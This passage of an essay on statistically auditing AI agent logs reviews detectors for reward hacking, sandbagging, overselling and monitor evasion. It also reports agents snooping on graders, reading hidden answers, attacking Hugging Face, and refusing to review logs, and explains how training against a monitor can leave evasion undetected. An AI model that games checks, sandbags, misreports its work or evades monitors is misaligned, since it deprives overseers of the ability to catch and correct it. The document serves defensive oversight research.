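| Specification gaming | Ratio of the measured reward to the true objective | 0.758 |
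| Proxy optimization | Falling correlation between the measured reward and the true objective | 0.759 |
| Objective misalignment | Perplexity of three-action sequences | 0.787 |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the usual range | 0.789 |
| Reward tampering | Unusual statistics of the reward over time | 0.792 |
| Wireheading | Interference with the code that computes the reward | 0.796 |
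| None removed | | 0.800 |

With all six detectors, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7%. Given the share of hacks, this implies a false-positive rate of about 6%.

The two detectors that matter most compare the measured reward with the true objective. Researchers can define the true objective in a simulation and measure it in every episode, but an auditor usually can't, because a firm that could measure what it really wanted would probably reward the agent for that. Action sequences contributed much less. Removing the perplexity test lowered the F1 score by only 0.013.

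The best general-purpose anomaly detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal runs and flags those it reproduces badly. It had a precision of 72.4%, a recall of 67.1% and an F1 score of 0.696. It used states, actions and rewards, so some of its disadvantage may come from not having the true objective.

Experts did not label 13,091 of the study's 15,247 episodes. Shihab and colleagues counted one of those as a hack if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, and they calculate precision and recall only from the expert labels. A new detector trained on the detector-generated labels would learn to imitate the old detectors, including their mistakes. In 18.3% of the detector-labelled episodes, only one or two detectors raised a flag, so the rule treated even those with subtle hacking as clean.

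In January 2026, Shihab and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new version centers on a test that alters an output and scores it again. If changing the formatting moves the score much more than changing the content, the agent may have been exploiting the scorer. The revision describes the method quite differently but reports the same precision and recall as before on the same number of episodes, which is a reason for caution about both versions of the result. For language models, it reports a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on 1,200 human-labelled examples. The test requires access to the scorer, so a log alone is not enough to run it.

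### A detector trained on command-line runs

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a detector on the logs of language-model agents. They used 7,114 runs from Terminal-Wrench, a public collection of command-line tasks with automatic checks that an agent can cheat. In 2,386 of the runs, the agent was told to hack the check and did so. In 2,376, it was told the same but either solved the task properly or earned nothing. In the other 2,352, it was not told to hack the check and solved the task properly.

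The detector works in three steps:

- A small network reads the log and produces an embedding of 128 numbers.
- Each training run has three yes-or-no labels: whether it earned the reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the agent had instructions to hack. Training adjusts the network so that the distance between two embeddings grows with the number of labels on which the runs differ.
- A logistic regression turns the embedding into a probability that the run is a hack.

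The results below are for tasks that do not appear in the training data. Ranking accuracy is again the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen hack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean run.

| Training logs | Test logs | Hacks caught at 5% false positives | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, commands and outputs | Messages, commands and outputs | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| Messages, commands and outputs | Commands and outputs | 8.5% | 62.1% |
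| Commands and outputs | Commands and outputs | 22.8% | 76.3% |

The result in the first row is impressive for a network that Belenky and colleagues trained on a laptop. On a subset of the test runs, the network caught 91% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, while GPT-5.4 caught 71% by reading the logs. By a rough estimate, the network also costs ten thousand times less per run than GPT-5.4.

But it relies on the agent's messages, which differ between the two groups for a reason unrelated to hacking. Terminal-Wrench used a language model to rewrite the messages in the hacking runs to remove references to the instructions, but did not do this to the clean runs. The network may therefore have learned partly to recognize the rewriting. One could test this by rewriting the clean runs in the same way and seeing whether the detector starts to flag them.

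The bottom row avoids that problem and is closer to what an auditor could expect from an action log without messages. At a 5% false-positive rate, such a detector misses more than three quarters of hacks. GPT-5.4 caught more from the same material, detecting 44% of hacks from commands and outputs in the benchmark's own tests.

Belenky and colleagues also examined which commands the commands-only detector relies on. The hacks it caught tended to include searches for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. Those it missed consisted mostly of listing and reading files, which honest agents do all the time. The detector has learned to recognize commands used to snoop around a grader, which would not help it detect a purchasing agent that keeps its orders under $500.

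### When hacking becomes visible

To find where in a run the evidence lies, Belenky and colleagues deleted one action at a time and recorded how much the full detector's score changed. In hacking runs, 54% of the total change came from the first fifth of the actions. The agent typically inspected the checking code before exploiting it.

Agents that hack without instructions seem to start later. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 language models 38 research tasks and found 105 spontaneous hacks. For 57 hacked runs from nine models, they used a language model to mark the first step at which the agent showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. It found such a step in 51 runs, at a median of 71% of the way through the run. One of the 51 steps fell in the first third of its run, and 30 fell in the last third.

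The two studies measure different things, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap. An agent told to cheat can begin by looking for the checker, whereas one told to solve a task usually tries to solve it first. In 27 of the 51 runs, the agent turned to hacking after seeing something such as exposed answers or a lenient scoring rule. In the other 24, the turn to hacking appeared in the agent's recorded reasoning, so a log of tool calls might contain no sign of it until the agent acted.

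The runs had a median of eight steps, so 71% of the way through is roughly the sixth step. An eight-step run contains only six three-action sequences, which is very little for a statistical test. A monitor that judged runs by their opening steps would miss most of these hacks, and even if it waited until the end, it would often have only two or three relevant steps.

### Hard tasks look like bad behavior

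The same models hacked 30.5% of the time on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of the time on tasks that required a specific piece of software. A detector trained on all these runs together could do fairly well just by recognizing open-ended tasks.

CoderForge-Preview, a public collection of 413,278 coding-agent runs, shows how large this effect can be. Agents attempted many of its tasks several times, and some attempts passed the tests while others failed. In a subset of 77,169 runs, a randomly chosen failed run has more shell commands than a randomly chosen successful one 70% of the time. When both runs are attempts at the same task, the figure is 53%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Most of the apparent difference came from hard tasks, which take more commands and fail more often.

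A few differences remain between runs of the same task. The table covers only the first 30% of each run. For pairs in which only one run has the feature, it shows how often that run is the one that failed.

| Feature of the early part of the run | Points to the failed run | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an identical command | 59.6% | 6,510 |
| Edits three or more files | 63.7% | 2,428 |
| Edits five or more files | 71.4% | 322 |

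These patterns are real but too weak for judging a single run, and they are easy to misread in a small sample. In a first analysis of 2,000 runs, a long stretch of initial thinking pointed to failure in 59.5% of pairs, but this fell to 51.0% with the larger set. The figure for repeated commands rose from 52.3% to 59.6%.

A failed run doesn't necessarily involve misconduct, and an agent that hacks the tests counts as a success here because it passes them. This analysis is useful to an auditor mainly for its method of comparing runs on the same task.

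### Which model is acting, and under what pressure

Logs can also reveal which model produced them. Huang and colleagues had agents write summaries of exploits they had used in a separate experiment that permitted hacking. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had written a summary 36% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common model. When a language model rewrote all the summaries in a fixed format, the classifier's accuracy fell to 18%, while the type of exploit remained just as easy to predict, at 78% to 79%. Much of what identified the model was therefore its writing style.

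A detector can score well on a test for optimization by recognizing which model produced each run, without detecting optimization itself. Suppose model A hacks in 40 of 100 runs and model B in 5 of 100. A detector that flags every run by model A catches 40 of the 45 hacks. Its ranking accuracy is 75%, counting ties as half, close to that of Belenky and colleagues' commands-only detector. Yet within either model's runs, it does no better than chance. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each model.

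To test whether a limit changes an agent's behavior, an auditor can keep the model fixed and train a classifier to tell runs with the $500 threshold from runs without it. The auditor first has to remove entries that the harness creates by itself, such as "held for approval", because they appear only when there is a threshold and would let the classifier sort runs without using the agent's actions. Suppose the classifier then correctly sorts 118 of 200 new runs, half from each set. Guessing would do that well only about 0.7% of the time, so the threshold is probably changing the agent's actions.

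Such a classifier needs no labels for misconduct, and it cannot detect any.

### Making the labels reliable

A detector of reward hacking needs labels for misconduct, and its measured error rates can be no more trustworthy than those labels. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks, labelled hacks using hidden tests, language-model judges and detection of edits to the test files. The paper checked these methods against human review and found that the judges were highly effective in clear cases and that the hidden tests added little.

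In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant the exploits themselves, so detecting their use requires almost no judgment. They give an agent a text game, such as Wordle, and a small simulated file system. In some games a hidden file contains the answer, and in others the code has a bug that lets the agent break the rules. In two-player games, the agent can find a file with its opponent's instructions or one that lets it insert text into what the opponent sees. Ordinary code records whether the agent reads the file or uses the bug.

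Across 12 models, agents exploited a bug in 34.8% of three-game series, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, read a hidden answer in 12.7%, and tried to manipulate the opponent in 3.8%. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them.

Roth and colleagues also varied the environments' difficulty. They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle and made two other puzzles harder in other ways. Hacking became more common as difficulty rose for most models and games. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had ten runs, so the individual rates are rough, but the results are direct evidence that a tighter limit can make agents more likely to use an exploit.

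A recorded exploit is not always deliberate. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak agent may trigger a bug by accident. Repetition helps distinguish deliberate exploits from these cases. When agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games, those that had read the hidden answer once almost always did so again. An auditor could also check whether the agent's next guess after opening the file was the answer in it.

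Some gaming can't be reliably labeled in any single run, so a detector that scores runs one at a time would be unsuitable for it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) had models act as customer-service agents and told them to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. An agent can raise its ratings by leaving out the link when the customer is angry. One missing link isn't enough to show gaming, so they measured how much more often the agent omitted it for angry customers than for friendly ones. If the true rates were 30% and 10%, an auditor would need about 60 conversations of each kind for 80% power at the 5% level.

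### New tasks, new models and new exploits

Detectors trained on one kind of task may work on similar ones. Belenky and colleagues tested theirs only on tasks it had not seen, all of them command-line tasks. The commands-only detector ranked hacks against clean runs of the same task at least as accurately as it ranked runs across all tasks, so it wasn't just recognizing tasks that attract hacking. Moving a detector to a different field is harder. In their revised paper, Shihab and colleagues report that tracking the correlation between measured and true performance carried over directly from simulated agents to language models, but they had to redesign the alterations used in their stress test.

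There is less evidence about new models. Terminal-Wrench contains runs by only three models, and Belenky and colleagues did not test their detector on any others. It may work less well on newer models, as the detector of invented tables did when it missed most papers by one. Belenky and colleagues' detector also missed seven of 30 hacks it had previously caught, after a language model rewrote the agents' reasoning but left the commands unchanged. An agent trained against the detector might evade it more often.

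New exploits are the hardest case, and testing a detector on new tasks does not cover them, because the same exploit can work on many tasks. A fairer test would leave one type of exploit out of the training data. Roth and colleagues' environments would suit this well, because a researcher could train a detector on runs with hidden answers and then measure how many exploited bugs it finds.

Anomaly detectors trained only on ordinary runs, such as the perplexity test, do not need examples of an exploit, but they flag anything unfamiliar. If the firm gives its purchasing agent a new tool for comparing delivery times, every honest run that uses it will contain sequences absent from the training data. The auditor then has to collect new ordinary runs and refit the detector before its alarms are useful again.

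## False alarms and the choice of comparison runs

A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% can still raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a firm's agents complete 10,000 sessions and seriously misbehave in 2% of them. A detector that catches 98% of bad sessions and flags 5% of good ones will flag 196 of the 200 bad sessions and 490 of the 9,800 good ones, so only 29% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how this share changes with the false-positive rate and the share of bad sessions.

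| Bad sessions | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 2% | 1% | 196 | 98 | 67% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 196 | 20 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The table is favorable to the detector because it keeps the detector's power at 98% throughout. With a stricter threshold, a detector usually misses more bad sessions, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off in most of the language-model monitors it tested.

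### How common bad sessions are

The 2% comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding agent sessions by the research lab Transluce. The study looked for overselling, which means presenting work as more complete or better verified than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a review or check without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

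A language model did the judging, and the researchers developed its instructions in stages:

- Claude Fable expanded a short description and some annotated examples into a detailed rubric, which the researchers edited.
- They tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, checked the severe cases by hand and revised it.
- GPT-5.6 Sol argued against each severe finding and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.
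- Claude Opus 5 served as the judge.

In SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% of 3,671 and 0.1% of 3,627. The rate of about 2% therefore applies only to SWE-chat, where one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. Zhang suggests that this user's sessions may have contained explicit review rules, which would have given agents more to evade.

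The judge's false alarms could also inflate a rate this low. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean sessions, about half of the 1.9% would be mistakes. It probably errs less often than that, at least on sessions like Transluce's, where the rates were near zero. Both behaviors differ from spending close to a limit, which appears to have no published rate.

### Language models auditing agent logs

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well language models find misbehavior in agent logs. It used MALT, a dataset from the AI evaluation organization METR. METR (2025) had collected 103 runs in which agents hacked rewards without being prompted to, and reviewers had confirmed 1,014 other runs as benign.

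The dataset also covers sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks. Another model then removed mentions of those instructions from the agent's reasoning. METR had the reasoning from its other runs edited the same way, so that a detector could not succeed just by recognizing edited text, as the one trained on Terminal-Wrench may have done.

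Hall and Thompson gave METR's original prompt to GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71–81% for sandbagging, and says the sandbagging cases were all synthetic.

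These figures are less certain than they look. In METR's own test, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at the same false-positive rate, and GPT-5 was already the strongest monitor. METR warned that its estimates were noisy because there were so few hacks. The sandbagging result is an even weaker guide to real use, since an agent told to sabotage a task may do it more obviously than one that chooses to.

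A detector's alarms also look more reliable when the test set has a larger share of hacks than real use does. With 103 hacks and 1,014 clean runs, a detector with 98% power and a 5% false-positive rate gives about 101 true alarms and 51 false ones. Two thirds of its alarms are then correct, compared with 29% among the firm's 10,000 sessions. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study, so 40% of those alarms were correct.

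Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors are unsuitable where a firm must catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The second point needs a qualification. An auditor can estimate the share of bad sessions as

(share flagged − false-positive rate) / (power − false-positive rate).

In the example, the detector flags 6.86% of sessions, so the estimated share of bad sessions is 1.86/93, or 2%. But with 1,014 clean runs, the auditor can estimate a false-positive rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 percentage points. Across that range, the same 6.86% is consistent with 0.6% to 3.4% of sessions being bad. Estimating the false-positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 clean sessions.

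False alarms can be much worse in deployed products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 language-model evaluators that monitor an educational AI service. At first, only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The team then required unanimous verdicts from repeated runs of a judge, chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, and softened the rubrics. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%, and the evaluators still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures. That set doesn't measure how many subtler failures the softer rubrics now miss.

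### Many tests and correlated entries

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on an innocent log, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers each test's threshold to 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance below 5%. It also reduces power, so a test that had 80% power at the 5% level has about 41% at 0.25%. Choosing one or two tests in advance is often better than correcting for 20.

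A less obvious problem is that entries from the same run resemble each other. A purchasing agent that starts the day by choosing a cheap furniture vendor may keep using it, so 50 orders from one run contain less information than 50 orders from separate runs. If any two entries in a run have correlation ρ and each run has m entries, the effective number of entries is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the nominal number. With 50 entries per run and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 1,000 orders are worth about 170 independent ones. A test that ignores this has a false-positive rate of about 42% instead of 5%.

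In an earlier example, 65 of 1,000 orders fell between $480 and $500 with the limit, and 20 of 1,000 without it. Treating all the orders as independent gives a p-value below one in a million. If the orders came in runs of 50, with a correlation of 0.1 between orders in the same run, the p-value is about 0.04. That is still some evidence, but not enough for a firm to accuse anyone.

The auditor needs more runs. Longer runs would not help much, because at this correlation a run of any length gives no more information than ten independent entries.

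### Running the same agent without the limit

A comparison run needs to differ from the run under review only in the limit. For the purchasing agent, the auditor could proceed as follows:

- Save a set of purchase requests and the offers available for each.
- Replay them in a test environment with the same model version, prompt and tools.
- Choose at random which runs have the $500 threshold.
- Decide which quantity to compare, and how, before looking at the results.

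Random choice matters because a difference in a before-and-after comparison could come from a change in prices or a model update. Replaying the same requests also removes much of the day-to-day variation.

The method assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the replay as in deployment, which may not hold if it can tell the two apart. The computing is usually cheap. The data-analysis agents described earlier cost $1.68 a run, so 200 comparison runs would cost $336. Building a realistic test environment probably costs far more.

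Removing an approval threshold also removes the delays and the "held for approval" messages, and an agent might react to those rather than to the threshold. Moving the threshold instead keeps the delays and messages in place.

### Moved limits

Colombian public entities must use a tender for contracts above a certain value. This threshold differs between five bands of entities, grouped by budget, and changes every January. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) uses this variation to separate bunching caused by the threshold from heaping at round numbers. In its sample, 28% of contracts have values in exact multiples of one million pesos. The paper divides each contract's value by the threshold that applied to it, so that bunching caused by the thresholds appears just below 1, while the heaps at round numbers are spread across many ratios.

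A firm can create the same conditions by setting a $500 threshold for half of its runs and a $550 threshold for the other half. Suppose each half contains 1,000 orders, with these counts just below the two thresholds.

| Threshold in force | Orders from $480 to $500 | Orders from $530 to $550 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 65 | 14 |
| $550 | 22 | 51 |

The cluster moved with the threshold. If it had come from many chairs priced at $499, it would have appeared in both rows. This comparison assumes that nothing else changed with the threshold and that the agent knew which threshold applied. Like the bunching tests, the method works only for limits that the agent can cross.

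Raising the threshold to $550 for real purchases also lets orders between $500 and $550 go through without a manager seeing them. Lowering it to $450 avoids this but gives the manager more orders to approve.

### Placebo limits

A placebo limit is a value where no limit applies but the auditor runs the same test anyway. The earlier check for heaps at $399 and $599 was an informal version of this test.

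In their guide to regression discontinuity, Cattaneo and colleagues use placebo cutoffs to check estimates of a policy's effect. For the Turkish elections, they test every whole percentage point from −5 to 5 except the real cutoff of zero. At each placebo, they use only municipalities on one side of the real cutoff, so that its effect can't distort the comparison. A purchasing auditor testing a placebo cutoff of $450 could likewise drop all orders above the real cutoff of $500. One significant result among ten placebos isn't a concern, since chance alone often produces one.

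A limit that used to apply makes an especially good placebo because its appeal as a round number probably hasn't changed. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) tested a 600-yuan threshold after it had lapsed and estimated a response of only 1 yuan, with effects statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Placebo tests take little extra work because they reuse the existing log, but they assume that the placebo limits differ from the real one only in not being enforced. Chairs may cluster at $499 because vendors favor that price, while vendors have no similar preference for $450. Moving the real limit is therefore a more reliable test than using a set of placebos.

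### Shuffling whole runs

A permutation test deals with correlated entries without requiring an estimate of the correlation. Suppose the auditor has ten runs with the threshold and ten without it:

- Compute the share of orders just below $500 in each group, and take the difference.
- Shuffle the labels "with" and "without" among the 20 runs, keeping all the orders of a run together.
- Compute the difference again, and repeat for many shuffles.
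- The p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the original arrangement, with a difference at least as large as the original one.

Shuffling individual orders would break up the runs and bring back the false alarms. Shuffling whole runs gives an exact test if the auditor assigned the threshold at random and the runs did not influence each other. Runs whose agents share a memory file do influence each other, so the auditor should group the runs that share a file and shuffle whole groups.

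The main drawback is that this method needs many runs. The group labels can be arranged in 184,756 ways with ten runs in each group, but in only 20 ways with three in each. With three, the p-value therefore can't fall below 0.05, however many orders each run contains.

### Conformal p-values

A firm may want to check each new run instead of comparing two groups. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to turn almost any anomaly score into a valid p-value. The auditor fits the score on some clean runs and sets aside n others for calibration. If k of the n calibration runs look at least as suspicious as the new run, its p-value is

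(k + 1) / (n + 1).

If three of 199 calibration runs look at least as suspicious as the new run, the p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. The score can be a perplexity, a standard deviation or the output of a trained detector, and a bad score reduces power without raising the average false-positive rate. The method assumes that the new run, if benign, comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. As with other anomaly detectors, a new tool or model version breaks this assumption.

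The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and the auditor has just one. With 199 calibration runs, a nominal 5% threshold typically gives an actual false-positive rate between about 2% and 8%. An auditor with an unlucky set would get too many false alarms for as long as they used it. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that protects most auditors from this, but it can have less power.

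The p-values are slightly correlated because every new run is compared with the same calibration set. This correlation can raise the false-positive rate when an auditor combines the p-values. For Fisher's method, Bates and colleagues calculate that the rate rises from 5% to 20.5% in large samples with three times as many new runs as calibration runs.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

A reviewer usually cares more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the share of innocent runs that are flagged. The false discovery rate is the average share of flags that are wrong, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a chosen level α. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the runs with the k smallest p-values.

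Suppose ten runs have p-values of 0.002, 0.009, 0.021, 0.045 and six values above 0.1. At α = 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags three runs. A plain 5% threshold would flag four, and a Bonferroni correction at the 10% level would flag two.

The standard procedure requires p-values that are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values meet this requirement. Flagging sessions also requires enough calibration runs. To flag 200 of 10,000 sessions at α = 10%, the 200th smallest p-value must be at most 0.002, which is impossible with fewer than 499 calibration runs.

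*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the false discovery rate is only an average. A 10% rate could mean that every flag is correct in nine batches and wrong in the tenth. An average may be acceptable for allocating reviewers' time, but it doesn't justify punishing everyone in a batch.

False discoveries are common when language models search for patterns without such control. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models propose behavior patterns in other models. With existing methods, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false. They then spent half of the queries on proposing patterns and half on testing them with fresh data, and applied a version of the procedure that allows any kind of dependence between tests. This lowered the false discovery rate to around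 the 10% target, but it also produced 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. An auditor who notices a cluster in one month's log can likewise test it on the next month's.

### Monitoring an agent continuously

Many firms will want to check an agent while it works, but repeated checks with ordinary p-values raise the false alarm rate. If an auditor runs a 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, an innocent agent has about a 19% chance of failing at least one.

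E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the agent is innocent. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the agent's innocence at fair odds. If the agent is innocent and each new bet is fair given everything that came before, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 (Ville's inequality). The auditor can therefore check after every entry and stop at any time.

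Suppose 2% of an innocent agent's orders fall between $480 and $500, and the auditor suspects that the audited agent's rate is 6.5%. Each order in that range multiplies the e-value by 6.5/2, or 3.25, and every other order multiplies it by 93.5/98, or about 0.954. After 60 orders, five in the range give an e-value of about 27, which is enough for an alarm, while four give about 8, which is not. If the true rate is 6.5%, an alarm takes roughly 90 orders on average.

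This calculation assumes that orders are independent and that the innocent rate is 2%. If the rate is 3%, the bets favor the gambler even when the agent is innocent, and the 5% guarantee fails. A cautious auditor would set the innocent rate at the upper end of the range consistent with the comparison runs.

When orders are correlated, the auditor can place one bet per run by converting each run's p-value into an e-value, provided the p-values are independent. Madras and colleagues describe one such conversion, κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1 and chosen in advance. The conversion lets the auditor check the results at any time, but it reduces power. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single run needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20.

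According to *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), the average of several e-values is still an e-value, so an auditor could combine a bunching test and a variance test on the same log by averaging their e-values.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to agents, but to detect runs that would end in a wrong answer rather than misconduct. A separate model scored each step, and their method estimated how much more likely those scores were in failing runs than in successful ones. Because that likelihood ratio was only an estimate, a threshold based on Ville's inequality produced too many false alarms on two of the three main datasets. They instead set the threshold using held-out successful runs. This requires at least 59 such runs to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

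On a question-answering dataset, with the permitted false-alarm rate set at 40%, their method caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. The raw scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. The comparison favors their method, but either false-alarm rate would be too high for most auditors.

### Examining a flagged run

A flag is a reason to examine a run, but it doesn't prove that the run is bad. If the firm's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of the 686 flagged sessions in the first example, they will need about 170 hours and spend about 120 of them on good sessions. A second test can shorten the list. If it catches 80% of the remaining bad sessions and flags 5% of the good ones, it leaves 157 bad sessions and about 25 good ones. This only works if the two tests make different mistakes, and asking the same model twice may repeat an error.

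Bunching tests flag groups of orders rather than individual ones. Of the 65 orders between $480 and $500, about 20 would have been there without the limit, and the test doesn't identify which ones. A reviewer has to look at the requests behind the orders, the offers the agent passed over and any instructions about cheaper items. Even when the test is right that the limit affected the orders, the reviewer will sometimes find that the agent was saving money in a way it was allowed to.

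Close examination can be expensive. METR (2026) estimates that it spent about $400,000 in API credits investigating how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson describe the evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, which works out to roughly $300 each, although the investigators also had 1.2 million file fragments to search. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did some of the reading, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Reviewers who rely on a model should check its account against the tool results.

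Human reviewers can also miss cases that the detector flagged. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies plant synthetic attacks and report what share reaches human reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. If a monitor sends 98% of bad sessions to reviewers and they escalate 80% of them, the whole process catches about 78%. GovAI also observes that a monitor's agreement with employees' reports proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

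Reviewers should record the outcome of every examination so that the firm can calculate what share of its own alarms are correct. They should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions. If they read 300 and find no problems, the rate of missed cases is probably below 1%, but that could still mean about 90 missed cases among the 9,314 unflagged sessions in the example.

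## How an optimizer could come to match natural noise

An agent can optimize against a limit and still produce a log that passes every test its auditor runs. Mimicry is behavior whose logged statistics match the reference distribution despite this optimization. A person or an agent may imitate ordinary records on purpose, but mimicry can also be unintentional. A firm can cause it by discarding whatever its detector flags, and a capable agent may not make the clumsy moves that a test is designed to detect.

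### Imitation, selection and accident

Deliberate imitation requires some knowledge of what ordinary records look like, and it works best when the imitator also knows the test. It often fails. In Hartgerink's experiment, most of the researchers who fabricated Stroop data used random number generators, but the variance test still ranked every fabricated dataset as more suspicious than the genuine ones.

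Selection requires no such knowledge. Suppose a firm tries 1,000 versions of an agent, of which 100 improperly split orders. Ninety of those split them in a way that the firm's detector flags 80% of the time, and the other ten in a way that it flags 5% of the time. The firm discards every flagged version, tests the rest on new tasks, and repeats. The table shows the expected numbers.

| Rounds of discarding | Easily flagged versions left | Rarely flagged versions left | Power against those left |
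|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 18 | 9.5 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 11% |

The discarding leaves only about nine of the 100 offending versions. But the detector would now flag only about one of those nine, so a firm that still assumed a power of 73% would estimate that only one or two were left. If splitting orders also raises the score, further training will make the remaining kind more common. In general, training an AI system against a monitor's signal can remove the signal without changing the behavior.

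A skilled agent can match natural noise by accident. Suppose an auditor looks for held orders quickly followed by cheaper ones. A weak agent orders the $538 chair, finds that the order is on hold, and buys the $489 chair. A more capable agent reads the purchasing policy first and orders the $489 chair straight away. Its log contains no held order, although the $500 limit affected both agents equally. A count of orders just below $500 would still include both purchases.

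GPT-5.2 may have come to match natural noise through greater skill alone. A detector of invented tables worked on GPT-4o's papers but missed most of GPT-5.2's, and there is no sign that anyone trained GPT-5.2 to evade it. Skill can also make an agent easier to flag. Qian's capable agents lost nearly all their variation, which a variance test would quickly detect.

### Traders who know Benford's law

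Customs fraud is a well-studied case of possible deliberate imitation. Importers pay duty on the value they declare, which gives them a reason to falsify it. Investigators sometimes check whether an importer's declared values follow Benford's law, and an importer who knows this can make up values that pass.

Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, developed tests to catch such traders. They explain that learning from past cases is difficult because confirmed frauds are rare, many others probably go undetected, and court judgments can come so late that fraudsters have already changed their methods.

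Their model of the fraud uses the significand, which is a number with its decimal point moved to just after the first digit. The significand of €3,640 is 3.64. In the "manipulated-Benford" model, a false significand is

D(A) + R(B),

where D(A) is the first digit of a number A that follows Benford's law, and R(B) is the remainder, the part after the decimal point, in the significand of an unrelated number B. If A is 3,120 and B is 7,640, the false significand is 3 + 0.64, or 3.64.

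A first-digit test uses only D(A), which follows the law exactly, so it flags these traders no more often than honest ones. Barabesi and colleagues suggest that a trader might correct only the first digit because the best-known tests use only that digit, and because legal and administrative constraints may make it hard to invent a full set of realistic values.

### Evidence in the remaining digits

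Benford's law also predicts that about 54.7% of remainders (the significand minus its first digit) will be below 0.5, because values become rarer as the significand rises. People who invent numbers may spread the remainders more evenly, which would bring that share closer to 50%.

Barabesi and colleagues test the remainders in several ways, including these:

- **Largest gap.** For every u between 0 and 1, compare the share of remainders at or below u with the predicted share, which is the sum of log₁₀(1 + u/d) over the first digits d from 1 to 9. With 500 values, a largest gap above 0.072 is significant at the 1% level.
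- **Equal sums.** Under Benford's law, the significands that begin with each digit should add up to about the same total. With 500 values that total is about 217, whether it comes from 150 significands averaging 1.44 or 23 averaging 9.49. The test measures departures from equal totals and subtracts the first-digit chi-square statistic, which leaves mostly the information in the later digits.
- **Combination.** Take the smaller of the two p-values, and use simulation to correct for having had two chances to find something.

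The table shows the power of each test in 5,000 simulations when the remainders are spread evenly. The false-positive rate is 1%.

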